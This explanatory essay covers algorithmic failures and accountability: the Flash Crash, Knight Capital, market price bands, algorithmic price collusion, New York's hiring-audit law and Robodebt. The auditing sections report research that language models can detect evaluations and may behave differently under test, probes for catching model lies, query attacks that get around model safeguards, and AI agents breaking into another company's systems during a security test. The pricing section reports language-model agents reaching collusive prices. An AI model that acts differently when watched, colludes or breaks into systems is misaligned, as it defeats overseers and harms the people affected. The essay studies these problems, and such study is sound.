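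At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic brake at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in E-minis for five seconds. It does this when waiting orders are about to move the price more than six index points at once. During the pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange doesn't execute them. It then holds an auction to find a new starting price. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise.

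Individual shares had no such pause, and many fell furthest after it. Trading firms' own automatic limits took effect at different moments, and many firms stopped buying because they could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real. Procter & Gamble was down 23% and, a minute later, 36%, although Berman estimates that $25 million of buying would have stopped the fall at 23%. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture went from $39.98 to one cent and back to $39.51 in about four minutes. The sellers at one cent had accepted "stub quotes", placeholder offers that dealers never expected anyone to take.

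### How two harmless rules become a loop

Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute. A seller's algorithm sells 9% of the previous minute's total. Fast traders pass each of these contracts along until it has changed hands k times in all, including the first sale. The total volume in a minute is then

volume = 10,000 + k × 0.09 × (previous minute's volume)

| Minute | Seller sells, k = 5 | Total volume | Seller sells, k = 15 | Total volume |
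|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 14,500 | 900 | 23,500 |
| 2 | 1,305 | 16,525 | 2,115 | 41,725 |
| 3 | 1,487 | 17,436 | 3,755 | 66,329 |
| 4 | 1,569 | 17,846 | 5,970 | 99,544 |
| 5 | 1,606 | 18,031 | 8,959 | 144,384 |

If each contract changes hands five times, the volume settles at about 18,000. If it changes hands 15 times, the seller is selling ten times as fast by the fifth minute, even though the number of people who want to keep a contract has not changed. The tipping point is about 11 trades per contract, where the number of trades multiplied by the seller's 9% share of volume equals 1. The seller and the fast traders could each test their own rule on past data without discovering this, because the danger depends on both numbers and neither firm knows the other's. A third rule, such as a limit of 1,500 contracts a minute, would stop the loop.

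The numbers are invented, and on the real afternoon volume also rose because falling prices made other people sell.

### Disputes over the explanation

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, objected to the attention on one seller. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume, and that the company sold more than half of them while prices were rising. In the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, the company accounted for less than 5% of sales. But a rule based on the previous minute's volume would produce a low share when trading accelerates. If volume doubles every minute, 9% of the last minute's volume is only 4.5% of this minute's. Berman replied to such criticism that the order did its damage indirectly, by changing how others traded over the next few minutes. This is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can rerun the afternoon without the order.

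High-frequency traders are also often blamed for the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade and the accounts behind it, and found that these firms traded in much the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before. That normal trading made the loop possible. All the firms acting as go-betweens, fast and slow, never held more than 6,000 contracts in total, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

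In 2015 the US government blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, for contributing to the crash by "spoofing", which means placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, checked this against millisecond-level data from the E-mini order book. They found that sell orders as far from the current price as his had almost no effect on later prices, and they agreed with the official report. They also argue that Sarao could not have foreseen the crash, even if it would not have happened without him. A judge sentenced him to a year of home detention in January 2020. The Los Angeles Times, in *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020), reported only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

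Menkveld and Yueshen suggest a further cause in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*. Normally, if a share is cheaper on one exchange than on another, traders buy it on the first and sell it on the second, so a large seller on one exchange indirectly reaches buyers on all of them. According to INSEAD Knowledge, prices on different exchanges diverged just before the crash, and the shares whose prices diverged first were the first to fall. This fits the official report fairly well, since a large sell order lowers the price more when it can reach buyers on only one exchange.

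It is not certain that the five-second pause ended the fall. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that the public record of share trades had fallen further and further behind, and that prices recovered just after the delay reached 90 seconds and the late trades began to carry a warning label. Traders may have returned because they could trust their data again. But most of the firms Berman's team interviewed used direct feeds from the exchanges and were not much troubled by the delays. Aldrich and colleagues call their finding preliminary, and the pause may have been necessary but not sufficient to stop the fall.

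### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight's failure had a much clearer cause. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, traces it to a function called Power Peg. Power Peg split a customer's order into many small ones and counted the shares until the order was complete. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

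In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers and missed the last, and Knight did not require anyone to check.

On the morning of 1 August, 212 customer orders with the flag reached the faulty code. It began sending out small orders and, without the counter to stop it, kept sending them. In 45 minutes it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 for each customer order. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing $3.15 billion of shares it did not have. While looking for the fault, its engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too.

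Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Senior employees later saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. If the position grew evenly, it passed that limit within the first second. The monitoring screen did not display the limit, lagged when trading was heavy, and could not block an order.

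Any of Knight's engineers could probably have understood the old code in an afternoon. They had the right and the skill to inspect it, but the firm was losing about $10 million a minute. Disconnecting the system would have been quicker, but it handled at least 1% of all US share trading, and Knight had given its staff no guidance on when to disconnect it. An employee who did so would have cut off customers based only on a suspicion.

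Knight's trading also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so some investors paid too much and others got a bargain. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under a rule that requires brokers to control such risks.

### The brakes, and how they have worked

The SEC had adopted that rule, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. It requires brokers to have automatic checks that reject an order before it reaches the market if the order looks like an error or a duplicate, or would take the firm or a customer over a preset financial limit. The rule had applied to Knight for a year when the accident happened. In its review, Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order system itself went wrong.

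A limit also helps less if a person can override it. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares created a $444 billion order by mistake. According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of the order, but the trader could dismiss a pop-up warning without reading the whole warning. An algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest of the order.

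European Union rules that took effect in 2018 also require firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", which can cancel all their outstanding orders at once. It would have spared Knight much of its loss if somebody had decided to use it, but it can't reverse trades that have already happened.

US exchanges first paused trading for five minutes in any large stock that moved 10% in five minutes. They then replaced this rule with price bands, according to the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019). Shares in most large companies may not trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $40, trades must stay between $38 and $42. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. The bands would now prevent one-cent trades in Accenture.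 The SEC approved them as a pilot in May 2012 and made them permanent in April 2019, according to the Federal Register (2020).

The bands were first severely tested on 24 August 2015, when prices plunged at the opening. Trading stopped 1,278 times, and 1,058 of these halts were in just 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* explains that other safeguards kept nearly half of the shares in such funds from starting to trade on time on the New York Stock Exchange. Traders could not tell what the funds were worth, and the funds' prices fell until the bands halted trading. But 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts, and funds that tracked shares on the Nasdaq exchange, which opened normally, were volatile too. The exchanges later changed how trading restarts,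 and a commentator in Markets Media expected this to reduce repeated pauses.

Berman described this problem in 2010, comparing the market to a stadium where half the crowd is standing and half is sitting. A brake on one part of a connected system can make the other parts harder to judge. A badly placed brake can even cause the rush it is meant to stop. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its share markets for the day after a 7% fall. Investors apparently hurried to sell before trading stopped, the rule closed the markets twice in four days, and the regulator suspended it. Brakes are also software, so they can malfunction. In June 2024 a fault in the published US price bands halted dozens of stocks, and shares in the investment company Berkshire Hathaway briefly appeared to have lost more than 99% of their value.

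Crypto exchanges have no shared mechanism for pausing trading. When a customer who has borrowed to buy a currency no longer has enough collateral, the exchange automatically sells the holding. The sale lowers the price, which can leave the next customer short of collateral. On 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China, exchanges closed more than $19 billion of such positions within a day, according to the data firm CoinGlass. Some fall in prices was a reasonable response to the tariff threat, but the forced sales deepened it.

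In 2026 the US exchanges asked to extend the price bands to overnight trading in two phases, which a notice from the SEC calls a "cautious approach". In their letter to the SEC, they said they expected the new hours to begin on 6 December. Fewer people trade at night, so a modest order can move a price a long way, and bands that suit the afternoon may be too narrow overnight.

### When the rules are learned

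Firms can also let an algorithm find its own rules by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated a market in which two such algorithms set the prices of competing sellers. Each algorithm kept an estimate of the long-run profit from every price it could charge, given the prices that both had charged in the last round. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate and sometimes tried another at random. After each round it corrected the estimate for the price it had used:

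new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next round)

Here α sets how fast the algorithm learns and δ sets how much weight it gives future profit. The algorithms could not communicate and nobody had instructed them to cooperate, but they typically ended up with 70% to 90% of the extra profit that sellers could make by acting as a monopoly. For example, if each seller would earn $100 under competition and $200 under monopoly, the algorithms would earn $170 to $190 each. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its own in response and then both gradually returned to high prices, which is also how human cartels punish cheats.

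In 2025, Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found something similar in simulated share trading. Some algorithms learned to punish others for trading aggressively. Others all wrongly learned to avoid aggressive trades after a few unlucky losses. In both cases, the algorithms earned more than they would have by competing, and share prices reflected less of what the traders knew.

Calvano's algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, which would be far too slow for most shops. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued in 2023 that such high prices may come from algorithms experimenting too little rather than from a clever strategy. But Sara Fish and colleagues reported in 2024 that pricing agents built on a large language model reached high prices quickly, and that seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. Stephanie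 Assad and colleagues found some evidence in a real market by studying German petrol stations that had apparently adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it.

None of the brakes would detect this coordination. A price band reacts to sudden movements, and coordinated prices may be steady. Competition law mostly requires evidence of an agreement, but these algorithms made none, and an inspector who read the code would find only the formula for updating estimates. She could still force one algorithm to cut its price and watch how the other responds, as Calvano did, but she would need access to both firms' systems or good copies of them.

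### Who may impose the risk

The legal scholar George Fletcher argued in 1972 that someone who imposes a much greater risk on others than they impose on her should pay for the harm. Drivers endanger one another roughly equally, which is part of why people tolerate traffic, but fast trading looks like a case of the unequal risk Fletcher described. Many of the people who sold at absurd prices on 6 May were small investors with standing instructions to sell if a share fell, and they posed no comparable danger to the trading firms. The exchanges cancelled only trades at prices 60% or more away from those at 2:40 p.m., so someone who sold at 55% below the 2:40 price generally had to bear the loss.

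The SEC's order against Knight credits automation with faster execution and some lower costs, and defenders of automated trading usually argue that it has made trading cheaper for everyone. These benefits justify using computers, but not every increase in their speed, because being a millionth of a second ahead of a rival mostly moves profit from one firm to another. In 2015, Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed that exchanges collect orders for a fraction of a second and then execute them together at a single price. Tiny advantages in speed would then be worth very little, and firms would have less reason to take risks for them, though exchanges that sell fast connections would lose revenue.

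Trading this fast needs automatic brakes because a person can't intervene in a millisecond. Even with more time, a person may not be a good check, as in UnitedHealth's case. Automatic brakes are an acceptable substitute for understanding an algorithm when stopping it does little harm, people can undo most of the damage, and a computer can quickly measure the harm. Share trading meets these conditions fairly well, since a five-minute pause hurts few people, exchanges can cancel trades, and prices are public. Rotterdam could have safely stopped its welfare model on any day, but no quick measurement showed when the model had sent the wrong person to an investigator.

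A brake on trading also only gives people time to act, and they have to use that time. Berman warned that price bands treat the symptom, not the cause. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks traded on test data by mistake. It fixed that fault and added an item to a checklist, but it did not ask whether its other systems could send out erroneous orders, and ten months later one of them did.

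## New York's hiring audit law: what an outside auditor can find out

When trading software goes wrong, anyone watching the market can see it in public share prices. But an applicant rejected by hiring software sees only her own rejection, so she cannot tell whether the software treats people like her worse than others. Since 5 July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test those tools for bias every year, and to publish the results. It was the first law anywhere to require such audits of commercial algorithms.

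### Which tools the law covers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, rank or classify candidates, if it is used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. It exempts everyday software such as spreadsheets, calculators and junk email filters. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, then defined the quoted phrase narrowly. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

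Suppose two companies use the same program to rank CVs. The first interviews the 20 top-ranked applicants, while the second gives the ranking the same weight as a work sample and a reference. The law requires only the first to have an audit. Applicants cannot tell how much weight a company's staff give the ranking, and the UnitedHealth case shows that even a court can take a long time to establish how much staff rely on a prediction.

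The auditor must not have helped build, sell or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in it. But the employer chooses and pays the auditor. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city, ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses. Employers do not have to offer another way of applying unless another law, such as one on disability, requires it, although DLA Piper describes the notice requirement as a right to opt out. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

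Local Law 144 does not prohibit biased tools. An employer whose audit finds a large gap between men and women satisfies the law by publishing the result, although federal and state discrimination laws still apply.

### The impact ratio

The central number in every audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the group selected most often

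If a tool passes 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women, the selection rates are 60% and 40%, and the impact ratio for women is 40/60, or 0.67. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. To reach 0.8, the tool would have to pass at least 240 women.

Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, which can reveal gaps that the separate categories miss. For example, a tool might pass 60% of white men and black women but 40% of white women and black men. If the four groups were equally large, there would be no gap by sex or by race, but the ratio would be 0.67 for both white women and black men. The audit does not cover age or disability.

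The impact ratio doesn't account for who could do the job, so it resembles the first of Amsterdam's four measures, the share of each group flagged. It can also make a large difference look small. If a tool passes 99% of men and 90% of women, the ratio is 0.91, close to the 1 that equal pass rates would give, but women are ten times as likely to be rejected.

Many tools give each candidate a score instead of a pass or a fail. For these tools, the city's rule compares the share of each group that scores above the median (the middle score). If half the men and half the women score above it, an employer could publish a ratio of 1.0 even when it interviews only the top 5% of candidates and nearly all of them are men.

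Small groups are also hard to audit because chance can distort their ratios. If a tool passes every applicant with a probability of 60%, a group of 20 applicants will have a ratio below 0.8 in about one audit in eight by chance alone. The city therefore lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. This avoids false alarms, but the smallest minorities may never find out how a tool treats them. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) requires the summary to include the number of applicants in each category, so readers can at least see how much data each ratio is based on.

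The audit also covers only the tool. If the software passes women at 0.85 times the rate of men, and the recruiters who interview the remaining candidates do the same, each stage meets the four-fifths rule, but the whole process does not, because its ratio is 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.72. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite research in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI examined the model and only 3% examined the full system. They reviewed 58 documents on audits of how the parts of a system work together, and nearly two-thirds proposed a method instead of applying an existing one.

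### What employers published

In autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for audits, as a job seeker would. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that the students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

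The figures do not show that 95% of employers were breaking the law. If the students found no audit, the employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It might also have sent its notices by email, or hidden its report where the students could not find it. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider who finds nothing cannot tell whether the employer has done anything wrong. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One company said it had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York. Another had published an audit with a long disclaimer explaining why it thought it did not need one.

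The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so employers of warehouse or restaurant staff may behave differently. The number of published audits later grew. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 they could find up to early November 2024. They too had to search for the audits because there is no central register.

The published audits were remarkably favourable. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports the Cornell team found were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed by other researchers said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, though the tools in the published audits may have been more even-handed. Some of these auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The Cornell team found that one employer had taken down a report before the study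 began, and an archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

Employers have a good reason to withhold a bad result. A rejected applicant could use a published ratio of 0.6 as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit. The fine for not publishing comes to at most $547,500 a year if the city counts one violation a day, and a lawsuit may cost far more. Because employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, the results they publish will tend to be the good ones.

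### The city's own checks

Somebody with legal powers could find out what the students could not. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the city no power to investigate without a complaint. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, disagreed. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report the Comptroller's finding that the department could look for violations itself but rarely did. (They work for a consultancy that offers bias audits, so stricter enforcement would be good for their business.)

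In a December 2025 review of the law's first two years, the Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same 32 cases, according to DLA Piper, including problems with the auditor's independence and the data behind the audit. When the staff called the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

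All 32 companies were on the list because they had published an audit. The review therefore compared two inspections of the employers most likely to be obeying the law, and neither inspection could provide evidence about employers that had not published an audit.

The department received very few complaints, and it replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. But an applicant who does not know that software rejected her would not know to complain. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised, for example, to ask for demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding unreported violations.

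That may change under a new commissioner. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, warns companies to expect more aggressive enforcement because the city has given the department more money, more staff and a new data analysis division. It advises them to make a list of their automated hiring tools.

According to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), Illinois has since January 2026 forbidden employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect and required them to tell workers when they use AI. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires detailed notices but no audits. But it lets courts consider an employer's efforts to test for bias when they judge a discrimination claim. This gives employers a reason to test that New York's law lacks, since a test in New York mainly creates evidence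 that can be used against the employer. Connecticut employers can still keep the results private until someone sues.

### How much an auditor needs to see

Local Law 144 requires an audit to report selection rates, which the auditor can calculate without access to the model. Vendors build most of the tools, but the law binds only employers, so typically neither the employer nor the auditor can see how the software works or what data it was trained on. Auditors under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, have a right to access a platform's data and premises, though whether an auditor needs this access depends on what they are trying to find out.

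In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested this by using neural networks as auditors. They trained each network, which they call a probe, on examples with known answers and then had it examine new cases. They varied the probe's access to the audited model, from its final answer to the raw score behind that answer and then to its internal layers. They also varied the number of queries put to the model and the size of the probe, which represents the auditor's computing power. They tried every combination to see when more of one resource made up for less of another.

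The first task was to measure a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If the averages are 0.60 for men and 0.40 for women, the gap is 0.20. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with gaps of different sizes and measured how far, on average, the probe's estimates were from the true gaps. An average error of 0.10 would be serious, since the auditor might report a gap of 0.10 or 0.30 when the true gap was 0.20.

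Going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03. These figures come from the best of 64 runs for each combination, so a real auditor, who gets one attempt, might do worse.

Elementary statistics explains why queries matter so much here. If an auditor simply compares the pass rates of m people from each group, and the true rates are p₁ and p₂, her typical error is about

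√(p₁(1 − p₁)/m + p₂(1 − p₂)/m)

If the true selection rates are 60% and 40%, the standard error of the measured gap is about 0.10 with 50 people per group and 0.01 with 5,000. Looking inside the model does little to reduce this error, because the gap is measured from the model's outputs. New York's law is well designed on this point, since an auditor with several thousand real decisions can measure an impact ratio quite precisely without seeing any of the vendor's secrets, as long as the decisions she receives are genuine.

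The second task was to detect false answers, where the auditor asks about one applicant and the company returns the model's answer for another. Her score is the chance that she finds a randomly chosen false answer more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect.

When the probe saw only the model's yes-or-no answers, it scored about 0.5 regardless of its size or number of queries, because a "yes" doesn't show which applicant it was for. Seeing the raw score added 0.08 on average, the layer nearest the output another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input 0.05 more. This brought the average to only about 0.69, though that average includes probes that had very little data to learn from. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it still carries traces of the applicant the model actually evaluated.

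For the third task, the researchers trained probes to detect lies told by four large language models, using replies in which a model had been instructed to deceive, and scored them on the same scale. Access helped here too, but nearly all the benefit came from the first inner layer the probe could use. With that layer, 100 examples produced a score of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 from 3,000 examples without it.

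With full access and the most data, the probes averaged 0.99 on this familiar kind of lie. They averaged 0.67 on new kinds, such as a model denying that it knows something when the user has stated a harmful purpose. On one new kind, the probes for two of the models scored slightly below 0.5. More training examples often worsened the results on new lies, perhaps because the probes had partly learned to recognise the instruction to lie. An auditor who tested her method only on familiar lies would trust it far too much.

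Goyal and colleagues conclude that regulators should decide on access, data and computing power together for each purpose. Their first two experiments used tiny models with five inputs, so the exact figures will not apply to a commercial hiring tool. The contrast between measuring a gap and catching a false answer will probably still apply, because it follows from what an auditor can learn from outputs.

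### Showing the auditor a fair face

A company can mislead an auditor without falsifying anything. Suppose its tool passed 600 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women, and the company gives the auditor 800 records, with 200 passes and 200 rejections for each sex. Every record is true, and the impact ratio is 1.0. In 2019 Kazuto Fukuchi, Satoshi Hara and Takanori Maehara showed that a company can also choose the records so that they closely resemble the full set in other respects, which makes the selection hard to detect even for someone with an independent sample. The auditor can prevent this by drawing the sample herself from a complete record, but she then has to know that the record is complete.

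If the auditor sends test applications to the system instead, the company can recognise them and answer with a fairer model. Volkswagen's software did something similar in its diesel cars, detecting emissions tests and reducing the exhaust fumes until they were over. An auditor can guard against this by using applications that look like everyone else's, or by checking the system's answers against the results real applicants received. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that language models can often detect when they are being evaluated, so such a model might behave differently in a test even if its developer is honest.

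The yearly audit schedule also favours the company. Each audit describes the tool as it was at the time, and a vendor that updates its model every month may have changed the tool eleven times before the next audit.

Nobody has shown that employers in New York use these tricks. They hardly need to, since they can withhold a bad report or decide that the law does not apply. If a future law closed those gaps, employers would have more reason to deceive the auditor.

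The auditor may also prefer not to look too closely, since the company that pays her can hire someone else next year. The best evidence on this comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo and colleagues. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. New York could assign bias auditors in the same way, but it would first have to know which employers need one.

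### Why companies limit access

Companies have real reasons to limit auditors' access. A model may be a vendor's most valuable trade secret, and the records behind it contain personal data that applicants supplied to get a job. Access also creates security risks, even when auditors can only send queries. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used ordinary queries to work out features of a hidden model, recover training data and find ways around a model's safeguards. Rivals can also train their own model on the answers. A hiring vendor might add that if its model's weights leaked, applicants would fill their CVs with words that raise their scores.

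These reasons justify conditions on access, but the conditions can determine what an audit finds. After AI agents made by OpenAI broke into another company's systems during a security test in July 2026, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Working inside the company, they could learn things that outsiders could not learn by sending queries. But any new question raised by their answers was outside their remit, and readers cannot judge the importance of what the company removed.

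A hiring audit from 2021 involved a similar exchange. Pymetrics, which assessed job candidates with computer games, let Christo Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern University examine its source code. They confirmed that the company tested its models against the four-fifths rule as it had promised. They had deeper access than Local Law 144 guarantees, but pymetrics paid for the audit, several of its employees co-wrote the published paper, and the audit did not examine whether the games identified good workers.

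Cryptography may make some of these compromises unnecessary. In 2024 Suppakit Waiwitlikhit and colleagues described a method in which a company first publishes a kind of sealed fingerprint of its model and data. It can then prove mathematically that an audit result was computed from exactly that model and those data, without revealing either. This would prevent a company from using a fairer model for the audit, provided someone also checks that the fingerprinted model is the one it uses on applicants. The proofs require so much computing that the method is still impractical for the largest models.

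### One tool at many employers

Even a perfect audit of each employer would miss the harm done when every employer rejects the same qualified people. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of their qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified applicant is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same tool with the same threshold, the chance is 20%. Out of 1,000 qualified people who apply to all ten, 200 would be rejected everywhere if the employers shared a tool, but almost certainly none would be if the mistakes were independent. Both cases produce 2,000 wrong rejections in total, 200 per employer, so the ten audits would give the same results.

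Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an employer does not usually wrong someone just by rejecting her for an arbitrary reason, such as a meaningless pattern in its data. She can still apply elsewhere. They see a moral problem when every employer rejects her for the same arbitrary reason, because this closes off a whole area of life to her. They consider adding some randomness to the decisions as one remedy, so that the same people do not lose every time.

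Employers may also lose when they use the same algorithm. Suppose two firms each hire one of three applicants, two good and one poor, and the first firm chooses first. Human recruiters always rank a good applicant first, and are equally likely to favour either of the two, but 30% of the time they rank the poor applicant second instead of last. An algorithm makes that mistake only 20% of the time. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm must take the second name on the same list, so it hires the poor applicant 20% of the time. If each firm has its own recruiter, the second firm hires the poor applicant only when the first firm has taken the second recruiter's first choice (half the time) and the second recruiter has ranked the poor applicant second (30% of the time). That happens 15% of the time, so the firms do better with the less accurate recruiters because each recruiter ranks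 the applicants independently.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, 2021) proves that, under some conditions, two firms each gain by switching to the same more accurate algorithm, whatever the other does, yet together end up with worse employees than if neither had switched. An audit of a single firm would not reveal this problem, and the firm could not solve it alone.

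To measure how often the same people lose everywhere, *Picking on the Same Person?* (2022), by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, proposes dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. In the example with ten employers, the ratio is about two million, but with only two employers it is 0.2/0.04, or 5. In the paper's experiments, models that shared training data reliably failed more of the same people. Models built on the same large general-purpose model did so only sometimes, so using different vendors may or may not help. A 2023 follow-up by Connor Toups, Bommasani, Creel and others looked at commercial systems for recognising text, images and speech. It found that every system failed the same people more often than chance would predict, and that improvements to one system rarely helped those people.

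In a California lawsuit, Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software, and that all of them turned him down. He alleges discrimination by race, age and disability, which Workday denies. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. The employers presumably set different requirements, and the rejections alone do not prove that the software caused them. An audit under Local Law 144 would not resolve the dispute, because it would cover one employer at a time and would not test for age bias.

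An auditor would have to follow the same applicants from one employer to the next to find people whom a tool rejects everywhere they apply. Often only the vendor holds the records needed, and New York's law places no duties on vendors. Linking the records would also create a file on every rejected applicant, which is a serious privacy risk. A vendor could do the matching itself and publish only the share of applicants whom its tool rejected at every employer they tried. Some of those applicants will have been unqualified for all the jobs, so the auditor would also need to have people or a different tool review a sample of their applications and see how many would have got an interview.

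## Robodebt: who is responsible for an automated decision

An audit can establish that a system treated people wrongly, but someone still has to take responsibility. Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated system to claim welfare debts from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. The system was officially called the Online Compliance Intervention but is commonly known as Robodebt, and its method was unlawful.

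Some philosophers argue that a machine that learns for itself can do harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. Robodebt is a useful test of this idea because it involved no machine learning. Its rule was a simple average, but investigators still did not finish working out who was to blame until 2026.

### An average that created debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services every two weeks. Robodebt compared these reports with the yearly totals that employers reported to the tax office.

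Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses her job, and spends the next 13 fortnights on benefit. She truthfully reports that she earned nothing in that time. If the employer's record covers the whole tax year, the system spreads her pay over 26 fortnights, which makes A$1,000 each. It then compares this with the zeros she reported:

13 × (A$1,000 − A$0) = A$13,000

She now appears to have hidden A$13,000. Her debt would be smaller than that, because benefits fall gradually as income rises. Suppose, with invented rates, that she receives A$500 a fortnight, can earn A$100 before her benefit falls, and loses 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar. An income of A$1,000 a fortnight would cut her benefit by A$450, so her debt over 13 fortnights would be A$5,850. A 10% penalty brings this to A$6,435, nearly all of the A$6,500 she received.

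Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. But Peter Whiteford, an expert who advised the later inquiry, explained on Austaxpolicy that many people on benefits do casual work, and that students' earnings are uneven because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Before Robodebt, officials used averaging only occasionally, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that her pay had been steady. An annual total is a good reason to ask someone about her income, but it doesn't show which fortnight she earned it in.

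### Proving one's innocence

Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 mismatches a year and could ask employers for records. The new plan covered 866,857 mismatches from three tax years, and the government expected it to save about A$1 billion. The plan could cover that many mismatches only by taking most of the staff out of the process.

Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces the inquiry's account of what replaced them. Recipients had to explain the difference online. If they did not reply, or if they agreed with the tax office's figure, the system averaged it. The woman in the example did earn A$26,000, so honestly confirming the figure would have triggered the false debt.

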